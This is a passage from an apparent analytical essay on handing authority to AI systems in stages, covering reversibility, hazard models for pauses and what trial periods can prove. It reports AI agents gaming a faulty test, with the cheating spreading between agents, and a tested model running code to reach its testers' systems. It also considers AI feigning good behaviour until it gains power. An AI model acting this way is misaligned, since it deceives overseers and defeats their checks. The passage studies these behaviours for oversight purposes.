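For a transfer, this suggests early steps that are somewhat bolder than planners' current confidence supports, and later steps that are more cautious. It also gives a reason to hold at a stage. In models where each action produces a single piece of evidence, planners learn nothing more once they stop acting. But an AI that keeps its present authority produces evidence every month, so planners can keep learning while they hold. The analogy is weaker for large risks, because each adopter in the model is tiny and a bad technology harms adopters one at a time. A single step in a transfer might give an AI enough power to prevent every later decision, and no amount of information for later decisions would justify that step.

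The results change when people decide separately, because each would rather let others go first and learn from their experience. In one example from Laiho and colleagues, the adopter who would bring the total to a tenth of the population would adopt at 36 percent confidence if no further evidence were coming. If that adopter can watch others, the threshold rises to about 67 percent. Even with very precise signals, separate adopters learn slowly because nobody wants to be first, whereas a central planner would learn the truth almost at once.

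Several careful AI developers could get stuck in the same way, each waiting for another to run the first stage. Sharing the cost of one stage and all of its results would help. Competition may instead push them to start too early, and if a developer keeps its results secret, the others can't learn from them.

### Irreversible action and irreversible delay

Climate economists have long dealt with two kinds of irreversibility that are reasons for opposite actions. Kolstad (1996) describes both in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so people who expect to learn more about the damage may want to emit less now. But money spent on pollution-control equipment is hard to recover, so they may also want to invest less now in case the equipment proves unnecessary. Economists who have modelled both effects disagree about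 which is larger.

In a transfer, authority that people cannot recover is like the sunk investment, which is a reason to wait, while the danger that builds up outside is like the greenhouse gases, which are a reason to act. Some of that danger would remain even if the world later became more careful, because thieves would still have any dangerous model they had copied and rivals would still know how to train one. A month of exposure is also irreversible in a simpler sense, because people cannot undo having taken the risk.

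*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) shows how to put both kinds into one calculation. It considers an authority deciding whether to build a plant to treat polluted water entering a lake. If the authority builds the plant and then learns that the lake was safe, it can let the pollution resume. If it waits and the lake passes a point of no return, anything it learns afterwards comes too late to save the lake. As with land, the paper compares how much later information is worth if the authority acts now and if it waits, but here the difference can favour acting now.

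Suppose that planners could wait until they knew for certain whether the AI was trustworthy, but with a 20 percent chance of an outside catastrophe in the meantime, also worth −150. An immediate transfer to a trustworthy AI would have prevented this catastrophe. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 70 − 0.2 × 150 = 26, almost the same as the 25 from transferring now. If the chance of catastrophe were 10 percent, waiting would be worth 48. Planners therefore need an estimate of the outside danger to choose between waiting and transferring, even if they already know that a transfer is irreversible and that delay is risky.

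The possibility that an action cannot be reversed matters to a decision, even when it is uncertain, if people might later want to change course. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that people should invest less at first if they may be unable to reduce the investment later, and more if they may be unable to increase it. If they may be unable to adjust it in either direction, the best initial investment could be larger or smaller.

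Irreversibility does not matter if people would never want to change course. Kolstad, and Alistair and David Ulph in a 1997 paper, model the irreversibility of climate damage as a rule that emissions cannot fall below zero. This limit makes no difference if nobody would ever want to go below zero, however bad the news. The Ulphs had already written a paper in 1994 on why irreversibility may not require lower emissions today. Similarly, the permanence of a transfer counts against it only as far as people might later want to undo it. Outside danger is a reason for speed only if an earlier transfer would reduce that danger.

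### Whether people could really withdraw

A stage may be hard to cancel even when the rules allow it. Graham-Tomasi describes one position as more flexible than another if people can reach more new positions from it at the same cost. By this definition, reversibility is a matter of degree, and it can decline while a stage is running. Planners should estimate what a return to human control would cost after one month and again after six.

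Removing a cause does not always undo its effects. In Fisher and Hanemann's example, pollution drives the trout out of a lake, and cleaning the water may not bring them back because another species has taken their place. People who withdraw authority from an AI might likewise find that their former role no longer exists, because the staff who did the work have left, procedures depend on an AI being available, and other organisations have adapted to its speed.

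In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen across a whole society without any AI trying to seize power. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that let AI decide. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to learn it, so human skill may decline before the AI is ready. The companies that profit can use their gains to push law and public opinion towards further delegation. A state funded by taxes on AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to its citizens. People could eventually lose the ability to reverse the process without anyone having decided to give it up.

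Kulveit and colleagues discuss changes across the economy, culture and government, and their argument rests more on incentives and historical comparison than on measurement. A three-month stage inside one organisation would not cause all of these changes, but the same pressures could make withdrawal harder, especially if the AI has become the main adviser on whether its own authority should continue. Even an honest AI could influence that decision if nobody else understands the work well enough to disagree.

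Organisations also struggle to stop projects that don't involve AI. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, criticise describing any series of investments as an option. Investing in instalments limits a firm's losses only if the firm will stop after bad news. Unlike a financial option, a company's project usually has no expiry date and no market price that its owner cannot influence, and the people running it can always change the plan.

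They point out that nobody can prove that a project will never succeed. A team that misses a target may still reach it with more time, or find another use for its work. Top executives with many projects can easily drop one, but the managers in charge of it may have staked their careers on it. One technology firm used the name "death row" for projects that continued after it had formally recognised that they needed to end.

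An AI stage has the same problem, because engineers can respond to almost any bad result by retraining the system and asking for another month, and sometimes they will be right to. In the earlier example, a stage is worth 64 if planners always remove an untrustworthy AI after damage of 20. If they remove it only half the time and otherwise go on to a full transfer, the average loss from an untrustworthy AI rises to 85 and the stage's value falls to 44.5. If they never remove it, the stage is worth 25, the same as transferring at once.

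Adner and Levinthal's remedies are strict deadlines, milestones and a narrow scope that the team cannot change. These make it easier to stop, but firms that use them will sometimes abandon a project that failed at its original aim but led to something better. For a transfer, the equivalent mistake is to reject a trustworthy AI because of a badly designed test and face the outside risks without its help. Planners with a poor fallback have more to lose from this mistake, so they need to choose the grounds for stopping carefully.

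### Keeping people able to take over

To guard against lost skill, a government or company could keep the staff, legal powers and equipment it needs to run without the AI, and practise doing so. Airlines already expect pilots to be able to fly by hand when the automation fails.

The output lost directly to practice is easy to estimate. Suppose a department works without AI one day in ten and the AI makes it five times as productive. In ten days it produces 46 units of work instead of 50, a loss of 8 percent. Even if the AI made it a hundred times as productive, the loss would stay below 10 percent. An organisation far ahead of its rivals can absorb this loss, but one barely ahead may not be able to, and its leaders will be most tempted to cancel the practice when the AI is performing well and the exercise seems pointless.

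Other drawbacks are harder to limit. Reviewing an AI's proposals does not maintain people's ability to produce their own, and people learn to judge difficult work partly by doing it. Organisations would therefore have to train newcomers on tasks that the AI does better. The AI would also have to work in ways that people can follow. If it redesigns a network every week, staff who could run the old one may be unable to take over the new one, however much they have practised. Keeping the network understandable would slow the AI down, perhaps by much more than 10 percent.

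So the reply is convincing for a short stage with a narrow job, where people did the same work a few months earlier. It is weaker for a long stage in which the AI changes the work. It also does not cover an AI that actively resists, because skilled staff are useful only if they can still get into the building, the accounts and the computers.

### Scope, duration, stakes, records and withdrawal

Planners can still design a stage so that it teaches them more and is easier to end. In one possible stage, AI systems take over the defence of some of a company's data centres.

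A narrow scope makes it easier to keep a human team in reserve and to see whether the AI has gone beyond its job. The AI should not control the logs, the accounts that grant it access or the defence of the remaining data centres. Planners could learn more from a broader scope, because good behaviour in one job may reveal little about how the AI would use general authority. If they broaden the job, they can add decisions before they add powers that would help the AI resist being withdrawn. The best first job also reduces outside risk, as network defence does by making models harder to steal.

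How long the first stage should last depends on how quickly useful evidence arrives. Rare situations, such as a serious attack, may not occur within a month, which favours a longer stage, but each added month brings more outside risk and more dependence on the AI. A fixed end date helps whether the stage is short or long. If the AI's authority lapses unless people renew it, control returns to them if they can't decide, and supporters of the AI have to make the case for continuing. The reserve team must be ready on that date, because an undefended data centre would be worse than either keeping the AI in charge or handing over to the team.

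If the stakes are too low, the evidence is weak, because an untrustworthy AI loses little by behaving well when it has nothing to gain from misconduct. If they are too high, a single failure could be irreversible. Planners can look for a job in which misconduct would be tempting and harmful but the organisation would survive it. In the data centres, for example, the AI could deal with real customers and real attackers but have no access to the company's most capable models. This would keep the most dangerous powers out of the stage, but planners would learn less about how the AI would use them.

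Planners should record each important decision, the reasons the AI gave, any attempt it made to gain extra access and every time people overruled it. They need to store these records where the AI cannot change them. Having a human team decide a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers is also useful because it shows where human and AI judgment differ and keeps the team in practice, but it takes skilled people away from other work. Extensive records also take time to read, and they help with the next decision only if someone examines them before it is made.

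The best way to prepare for withdrawing the AI is to practise at least once while nothing is wrong. On an agreed day partway through the stage, the reserve team would cancel the AI's access and run the data centres for perhaps three days, and planners would measure how long it took to restore safe control. The exercise interrupts useful work and might show an untrustworthy AI how people intend to remove it. Planners can reduce that danger by keeping some controls on separate equipment that the exercise does not use. If the team cannot take over, planners should stop counting the stage as reversible and reduce the AI's authority until the team can.

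## Pricing an extra month in the risk period

A three-month stage can extend the risk period by three months compared with an immediate transfer. The added risk depends on the hazard rate during those months and on how much the stage itself changes that rate. Planners can weigh this added risk against anything they learn that makes the later months safer.

### What the hazard consists of

During a stage, the state hazards are outside risk and the danger that AI systems already in use might act against their developers' intentions. The step hazards are training stronger models and completing the transfer. A longer stage and useful early delegation affect each of these hazards differently.

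| Source of danger | Effect of a longer stage | Possible effect of early delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside risk, such as theft, misuse and war | Adds more every month | AI that defends networks or detects engineered viruses could lower the monthly rate |
| AI systems already in use | Adds more every month | New powers raise the monthly rate |
| Training stronger models | Postpones the danger or leaves it alone | AI that helps with safety research could make the step safer |
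| Completing the transfer | Postpones the danger | Evidence from the stage could lead planners to refuse an untrustworthy AI |

Suppose outside risks come to 1 percent a month. Waiting three months without delegating anything carries a risk of 3.0 percent. If an AI takes over some network defence, its new powers might add 0.2 percentage points a month while its work removes 0.4, which lowers the three-month risk to 2.4 percent. If its work removes only 0.1 points, the risk rises to 3.3 percent. A stage in which the AI does useful work can therefore be safer than waiting, although it may still be more dangerous than an immediate transfer to an AI that turns out to be trustworthy.

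The outside rate may also change during the stage. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that if death rates change sharply around when AI reaches general human ability, they are more likely to rise than to fall. Specialised AI could spread the ability to make new bioweapons or help trigger a major war, whereas new medicines would need long trials before they saved many lives.

Holding AI capability steady could lower the risk from outside the company. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, American AI companies are far from able to protect their models from hostile governments, so a rival may soon steal the best model of a company that races ahead. If the company improves its security during the stage and trains nothing stronger, thieves have less to steal. It loses much of this benefit if it continues training.

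### Waiting for a safer handover

In 2021 Damon Binder published a simple model of when to hand over to a superintelligent AI. Waiting exposes the world to a background hazard but gives researchers time to make the handover safer. According to the summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best time to hand over is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard.

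The reasoning takes only a few lines. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the handover then goes well. Let p be the risk of the handover, a the monthly rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and r the background hazard per month. Waiting stops being worthwhile when

a × p/(1 − p) = r, which means p = r/(a + r).

Suppose a handover initially carries a 20 percent risk, safety work reduces this risk at a rate of 8.6 percent a month, and the background hazard is 1 percent a month. Planners should then wait until the handover risk is about 10 percent, which takes between seven and eight months. Waiting raises their overall chance of success from 80 to 83 percent. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a month, they should wait almost three years, and if it is 10 percent a month, they should hand over immediately.

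Faster research does not always justify a longer wait. In the same example, planners should not wait at all if safety work reduces the risk by only 2 percent a month, because they would gain too little. If it reduces the risk at a rate of 50 percent a month, they should wait less than five months, because most of the danger is gone by then. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* finds the same pattern in a more detailed model, where moderately slow progress justifies the longest delays.

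That paper also counts the ordinary deaths that a successful AI might prevent. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 5 million a month, which is roughly 0.06 percent of the world's population. For planners who care only about people alive today, a month's delay is therefore about as bad as a 0.06 percent risk of killing everyone, even before they count any catastrophe. Planners who also care about future generations would give these deaths less weight relative to extinction.

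*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) was an early attempt to estimate the danger of waiting. McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. Most of the other figures came from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. State risks such as asteroids, nuclear war and climate change added about 0.003 percent a year. If those were the only other dangers, people could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk.

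Risks from new technologies other than AI made the comparison closer. These risks, which include engineered pandemics, came to about 8 percent over the century, similar to Ord's 10 percent for AI. Spread evenly, that is 0.08 percent a year, still much less than the one percentage point of risk that McAleese expected a year of research to remove. But the risk may not be spread evenly, and a dangerous invention could arrive during a long delay, before an AI that might have helped to control it.

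McAleese's figure for state risk, 0.003 percent a year, is too low for planners who are already in the risk period. A hazard of 1 percent a month is about 4,000 times as high. Depending on which figure is used, the same reasoning can justify waiting for decades or not waiting at all.

### Gan's hazard model

In Gan's model, the hazard changes as AI becomes more capable and researchers learn more about safety. The scenario starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is 75 percent.

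The hazard per month is

[h + k × pace] × e^(−S).

- **State hazard, h:** the monthly danger of operating a model with today's capability.
- **Step hazard, k × pace:** the danger per unit of capability gained, k, multiplied by the number of units gained in a month.
- **Safety knowledge, S:** the stock of methods for aligning, understanding and testing AI. It starts at zero, and each additional 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, halves the hazard.

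In the last month of the scenario, state hazard and step hazard are each 2.82 a month before any protection, or 5.64 together. By then a company working at full speed has accumulated 1.55 units of safety knowledge, which multiplies the hazard by e^(−1.55), or about 0.21, and so reduces it to 1.20 a month. A hazard rate can exceed 1, and a constant rate of 1.20 would mean about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within the month.

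The hazard starts at only 0.0047 a month. Capability rises slowly for about a year and then accelerates, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. As a result, three-quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

### The value of a month's pause

Suppose the company stops advancing capability for a month but continues its usual safety research. It then resumes exactly the path it would have followed. Gan gives the value of the pause as

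v = mA − w.

Here w is the hazard of standing still, which is the current model's state hazard after allowing for safety knowledge. A is the total hazard over the rest of the path, and m is the knowledge gained in a month. A little extra knowledge lowers every later hazard by about the same proportion, so the extra month reduces later hazard by about m × A.

At the start of the period, m is 0.086, which means that a month of research removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard. The hazard still ahead is 1.386, the cumulative hazard that corresponds to a 75 percent risk. The hazard of standing still is 0.00235. The value is therefore

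0.086 × 1.386 − 0.00235 ≈ 0.117.

A one-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent. Each further month removes somewhat less hazard because less remains. A 12-month pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, which is about as much as 7.5 months would remove at the initial rate. The probability of catastrophe is then 40 percent.

Gan's formulas give these values for pauses that begin later:

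| Start of pause | Hazard still ahead (A) | Saved by a month's learning (mA) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 15.9 | 0.94 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of an extra month turns negative at month 15.9, mainly because the current model has become so dangerous. Although about two-thirds of the original hazard is still ahead, the hazard of keeping that model is about 34 times as high as it was at the start, and a month of research removes no more hazard than the month of waiting adds. After that, less hazard remains ahead, and each month of waiting adds more than the last.

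If the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast. A month at the start is then worth 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If all the computing power serves customers instead, the company learns at half the usual speed, and pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

A month in which nothing is learned has a value of −w, so it only adds danger. Gan finds an exception if the company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, because the company can then spend less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels of capability. Even with useless safety research, a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk by 4.7 percentage points, but a pause that began after month 12.8 would raise it.

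This exception does not apply to every kind of slowdown. One of Gan's examples limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power throughout the period. If safety research does nothing, this raises the risk by 5.4 points because the company spends longer at every level. The benefit of catching up also depends on whether doubling the speed of progress only doubles the step hazard per month, as assumed. If very rapid progress is disproportionately dangerous, catching up after a pause could increase the risk.

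### When a later pause is better

Knowledge gained early protects more of the path, which favours pausing at the start. However, stronger models might help researchers to learn faster, and findings about an early model might not apply to its successors. Gan compares 12-month pauses in which the company moves its capability research computing to safety:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that survives to the end | Best time to start | Risk reduction from starting at once | Risk reduction from the best start |
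|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Starting the pause later makes a noticeable difference only if stronger models make research more productive and early knowledge also fades. In that case, a pause that begins at month 9.2 leaves a 27 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Even then, the decision to pause matters far more than the start date. Timing matters somewhat more if the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18. The best start is then month 26.1, and waiting until that point lowers the risk by about 6 percentage points.

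Others make a stronger case for saving the slowdown until late. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends reaching advanced AI quickly in many scenarios and then pausing briefly before full deployment. During the pause, researchers could examine the real system, and they might make very rapid progress for weeks or months before the easier problems ran out. The AI Futures Project also prefers to slow down late, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI systems can do more to help with alignment and governance.

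The disagreement is partly about how dangerous it is to keep a powerful AI without fully deploying it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, holding the system back is harmful mainly because people keep dying of ordinary causes and other background dangers continue. In Gan's scenario, the system itself becomes more dangerous while it is held back. A late pause would be much more attractive if the AI were well contained, but hard to justify if it could already sabotage its developers.

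### Whose estimates to use

Most of the important inputs to Gan's scenario are judgments by the AI Futures Project. They include the 18-month period, the 75 percent risk at full speed and a reduction to about 40 percent if governments cap the risk each company may take. The group offered these numbers as an example and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment.

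Gan then chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to that 40 percent. The benefit of pausing is therefore largely an assumption. The 40 percent judgment was about a system of regulation, and Gan acknowledges that applying it to a simple pause is a modelling choice. If research is half as productive and the full-speed risk is still 75 percent, the first month is worth 0.057 instead of 0.117.

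The equal split between state and step hazard is another assumption. It matters little at the start, when a pause adds almost no risk, but more late in the period. If all the danger were state hazard and the other inputs stayed the same, the value of a pause would turn negative about a month earlier.

Many estimates of the total risk are far below 75 percent. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25 percent chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, then raised it to over 10 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes an even wider range of predictions, from unprecedented abundance to human extinction.

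These figures are not all estimates of the same risk. The 75 percent is for a company that develops AI at full speed over 18 months. Carlsmith's estimate covers several decades and allows for the possibility that nobody builds the dangerous kind of AI, or that people control it. Someone could consistently accept both figures, although the gap probably also reflects disagreement about how hard alignment is.

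Gan reran the scenario with total risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, keeping the same proportional benefit from a pause. The hazard still ahead and the hazard of standing still shrink together, so pausing still stops being worthwhile at month 15.9. But the first month saves much less:

| Risk at full speed | Reduction from a one-month pause at the start | Outside hazard that would cancel the benefit |
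|---|---|---|
| 75 percent | 3.0 points | 11.7 percent a month |
| 25 percent | 1.8 points | 2.4 percent a month |
| 10 percent | 0.8 points | 0.9 percent a month |
| 5 percent | 0.4 points | 0.4 percent a month |

The last column gives v as a percentage. It applies to dangers that a completed transfer would prevent but that Gan's total leaves out, such as an engineered pandemic or a war. At an outside hazard of 1 percent a month, people who put AI risk at 75 percent should welcome the pause, while those who put it at 10 percent should narrowly reject it. Someone with a low estimate of AI risk could therefore still favour a pause if they think outside risk is comparably low.

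### Danger that continues after the transfer

Gan's main scenario excludes any danger after AI reaches the final level of capability, but real danger might continue. Growiec and Prettner point out that a misaligned AI could take over without causing extinction at once, and humanity might die out later, for example after the AI gained a new capability. They also note that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the risk from a takeover.

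Planners may not even know when the catastrophe has happened. The AI Futures Project considers signs as early as a chief executive losing the ability to turn off the company's data centres and as late as the deaths of a billion people. Governments might lose the power to intervene long before the later signs appear. Planners who wait for visible harm could judge a stage safe even though people lost control during it, so they should count exposure from the loss of control.

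Gan also tests versions of the scenario in which danger continues after the final level of capability and declines as safety knowledge grows. A well-timed 12-month pause with extra safety research still lowers the risk by about 55 points. Late slowdowns become much more useful because knowledge gained near the end can still reduce the risk over a long period of danger. For example, if the final model's full state hazard continues, requiring companies to do their research with older AI models lowers the risk by 30 points instead of 7.

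Danger that continues after the transfer also reduces the benefit of transferring quickly. If outside hazard is 1 percent a month before the transfer and 0.6 percent a month afterwards, a month's delay adds only 0.4 percentage points of risk. Planners who attribute the whole 1 percent to the delay are assuming that a completed transfer eliminates the outside hazard.

Lasting danger also reduces the value of survival. Harris, in *Summary*, explains an argument by the philosopher David Thorstad that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. If the world will always face a hazard of 1 percent a month, it will last another 100 months on average, so preventing a single 1 percent risk now preserves an average of one month. If the later hazard is only 0.1 percent a month, the same action preserves ten months. People who expect a successful transfer to make the world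 safe for a very long time therefore have more reason to avoid each percentage point of risk before it.

### From a research pause to a stage of delegation

Gan's model is about pausing AI development to do safety research, so applying it to staged delegation is an inference. The hazard still ahead would include the danger of completing the transfer. The hazard of standing still would include any harm the AI might do with the powers it has during the stage. Planners would also need to subtract outside risk separately, because alignment research does little to stop a war or a thief, whereas safety knowledge in Gan's formula reduces every hazard. If r is the outside risk that remains after the AI's useful work, the value of a month becomes

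v = mA − w − r.

A transfer with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe has a cumulative hazard of 0.223. As in the network-defence example, the AI's new powers add 0.002 a month and its work lowers the outside hazard from 0.010 to 0.006. An extra month therefore adds 0.008 of hazard, which is justified if what people learn removes at least 0.008/0.223, or about 3.6 percent, of the transfer's hazard. If the outside hazard is 0.030 before the AI's help and falls by the same 0.004, what people learn in a month has to remove about 13 percent.

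In Gan's model of a research pause, new knowledge makes every later AI safer. A stage of delegation may instead leave the AI exactly as dangerous as before and only help planners decide whether to give it more authority. In that case, the value of m depends on how well the stage distinguishes a trustworthy AI from one that is pretending, and on whether planners would act on evidence that the AI is untrustworthy.

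## Judging what a trial stage can show

If an AI holds limited authority for three months and nothing terrible happens, planners could easily read too much into that. Disasters may be too rare to appear in that time, copies of one AI may all share the same flaw, and an AI that wants more authority has a reason to behave well until it gets it.

### What a clean record rules out

Take an AI that has a fixed probability p of causing a serious failure each month. The chance that it gets through n months without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5 percent likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

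(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p means p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Zero failures in n independent trials therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The exact equation gives these limits:

| Clean months | Highest monthly failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63 percent |
| 12 | 22 percent |
| 36 | 8 percent |
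| 299 | 1 percent |

Showing that the rate is below 1 percent a month takes 299 clean months, or almost 25 years. If outside risk were also 1 percent a month, there would be a 95 percent chance of an outside catastrophe before the test ended.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian updating. Let t₀ be the time that a program has already run without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is

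[(b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t)]ᵃ,

where a and b describe what the observer believed beforehand. For an observer with no earlier opinion, the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). After three clean months, such an observer should give the AI a 50 percent chance of three more and only a 20 percent chance of another twelve.

People who start with more confidence can end with more, but the test adds little to it. Suppose a is 1 and planners already gave the AI an even chance of lasting 100 months, so b is 100. Three clean months raise b only to 103. People can be sure of very high reliability after a short test only if they were nearly sure of it beforehand, and they need good grounds for that earlier belief.

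Littlewood and Strigini were writing about software for aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. But nobody can confirm by flying that a system meets it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait about 10 billion hours on average to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

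Systems that receive inputs rarely are an exception if testers can run them quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 114 years become 1.3 years with a single copy. Some of an AI's most important decisions would also be rare, so planners could simulate many years of them in a few weeks. However, someone has to judge whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it, and the AI has to behave in the simulation as it would in real use.

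Fixing each failure as it appears also gives diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a military command system in which engineers corrected the program after every failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need a long run without failures before they can trust the corrected program. Planners who retrain an AI after a bad month face the same problem, because much of their evidence is about the AI before retraining.

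A series of successful stages is less reassuring than it sounds. If a method has worked n times out of n, an observer with no earlier opinion should put the probability that it works next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful stages, that would be 6/7, or about 86 percent. Even this estimate assumes that the sixth stage resembles the first five, which may not be true if the sixth gives the AI new powers.

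### Counting warning events

Planners can learn faster from events that are more common than disasters. *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's study of self-driving cars, compares deaths with injuries. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it does no worse. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could pass the equivalent test for injuries in about two months.

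For an AI, the frequent event might be an attempt to gain access that its job does not allow. Suppose it makes 10,000 decisions a month and planners see no such attempt in three months. By the 3/n rule, the rate is below 3/30,000 per decision, or one attempt a month. If planners also know that at most one attempt in 100 would lead to catastrophe, they can put the risk of catastrophe from such attempts below 1 percent a month. Watching only for catastrophes, they would have needed 299 months to reach the same conclusion.

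The one-in-100 figure must come from another source, such as deliberate attacks on the safeguards, and the whole calculation depends on it. Planners must also allow for attempts they miss. If their monitoring catches only half of them, the limit doubles to two attempts a month and the danger doubles to 2 percent. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often models cheated in its tests, it checked its detector against known examples to estimate how many cases it missed, and treated the totals as lower bounds.

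One of those cases shows why such events are useful. A setup error had made a test impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testers' own systems. The attempt set off a security alert and revealed a dangerous tendency to the testers without doing any damage.

Car injuries help us estimate deaths because the same mistakes cause both. Warning events are a weaker guide to the danger from an AI that is waiting for an opportunity. It could make no forbidden attempts for three months because it expects a better chance later. Counting warning events can therefore put an upper limit on the risk from carelessness and impulsive misconduct, but not from a patient AI.

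### Copies that fail together

A company could run 100 copies of an AI for three months and collect 300 months of experience. If the copies failed independently, a clean record would suggest that each copy's monthly failure rate is below 1 percent. But they are copies of one trained model, so a situation that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too.

As a rough guide, statisticians count n related observations as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.1, 100 copies of an AI count as about nine independent ones. Running them for three months then gives about 27 independent months of experience rather than 300, and a record with no failures cannot rule out a failure rate of 10 percent a month. If the copies always fail together, the trial gives only three independent months.

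Correlated failure also weakens safeguards that rely on one AI to catch another's mistakes. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers three programs that vote on every output, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at once. Each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about one in 100 million, but if they are not independent, it could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

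Having separate teams write versions of the same program improves reliability less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input was probably hard and the others are more likely to fail too. Models from different AI companies might therefore make some of the same mistakes, although they should still check each other better than copies of one model would.

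AI agents can also influence each other while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to measure how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem and tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade the agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

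In some experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. In others, Vaid placed 256 agents in a network, where each saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. These results are for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7 percent |
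| Saw only honest work in the team's record | 4 percent |
| Saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94 percent |
| Saw a cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, almost always rejecting it | 34 percent |
| In a network, with at least one cheating neighbour | 44 percent |
| In a network, with no cheating neighbour | 2 percent |

The share of agents that cheated in the networks rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Warnings from the honest agents kept that share to 12 percent. In teams, a warning worked much better if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. When it came afterwards, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the warning.

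The effect was not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. All 3,055 network agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. The experiments covered only programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The experiments show that this kind of influence can be very strong, but not how often it would arise in ordinary work.

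Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Redwood Research reports that in a 2026 security incident, an AI agent recognised that an action was outside its task but went ahead because its peers were doing the same. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly the behaviour spread between agents, since they may have found each other only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

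A stage that tests agents one at a time could miss most of the misconduct that would occur in a team. If the AI will later work in large groups, planners should test it in large groups where agents can see each other's work, and should plant some misconduct to see whether it spreads. They should also count a network of 256 agents as much closer to one trial than to 256.

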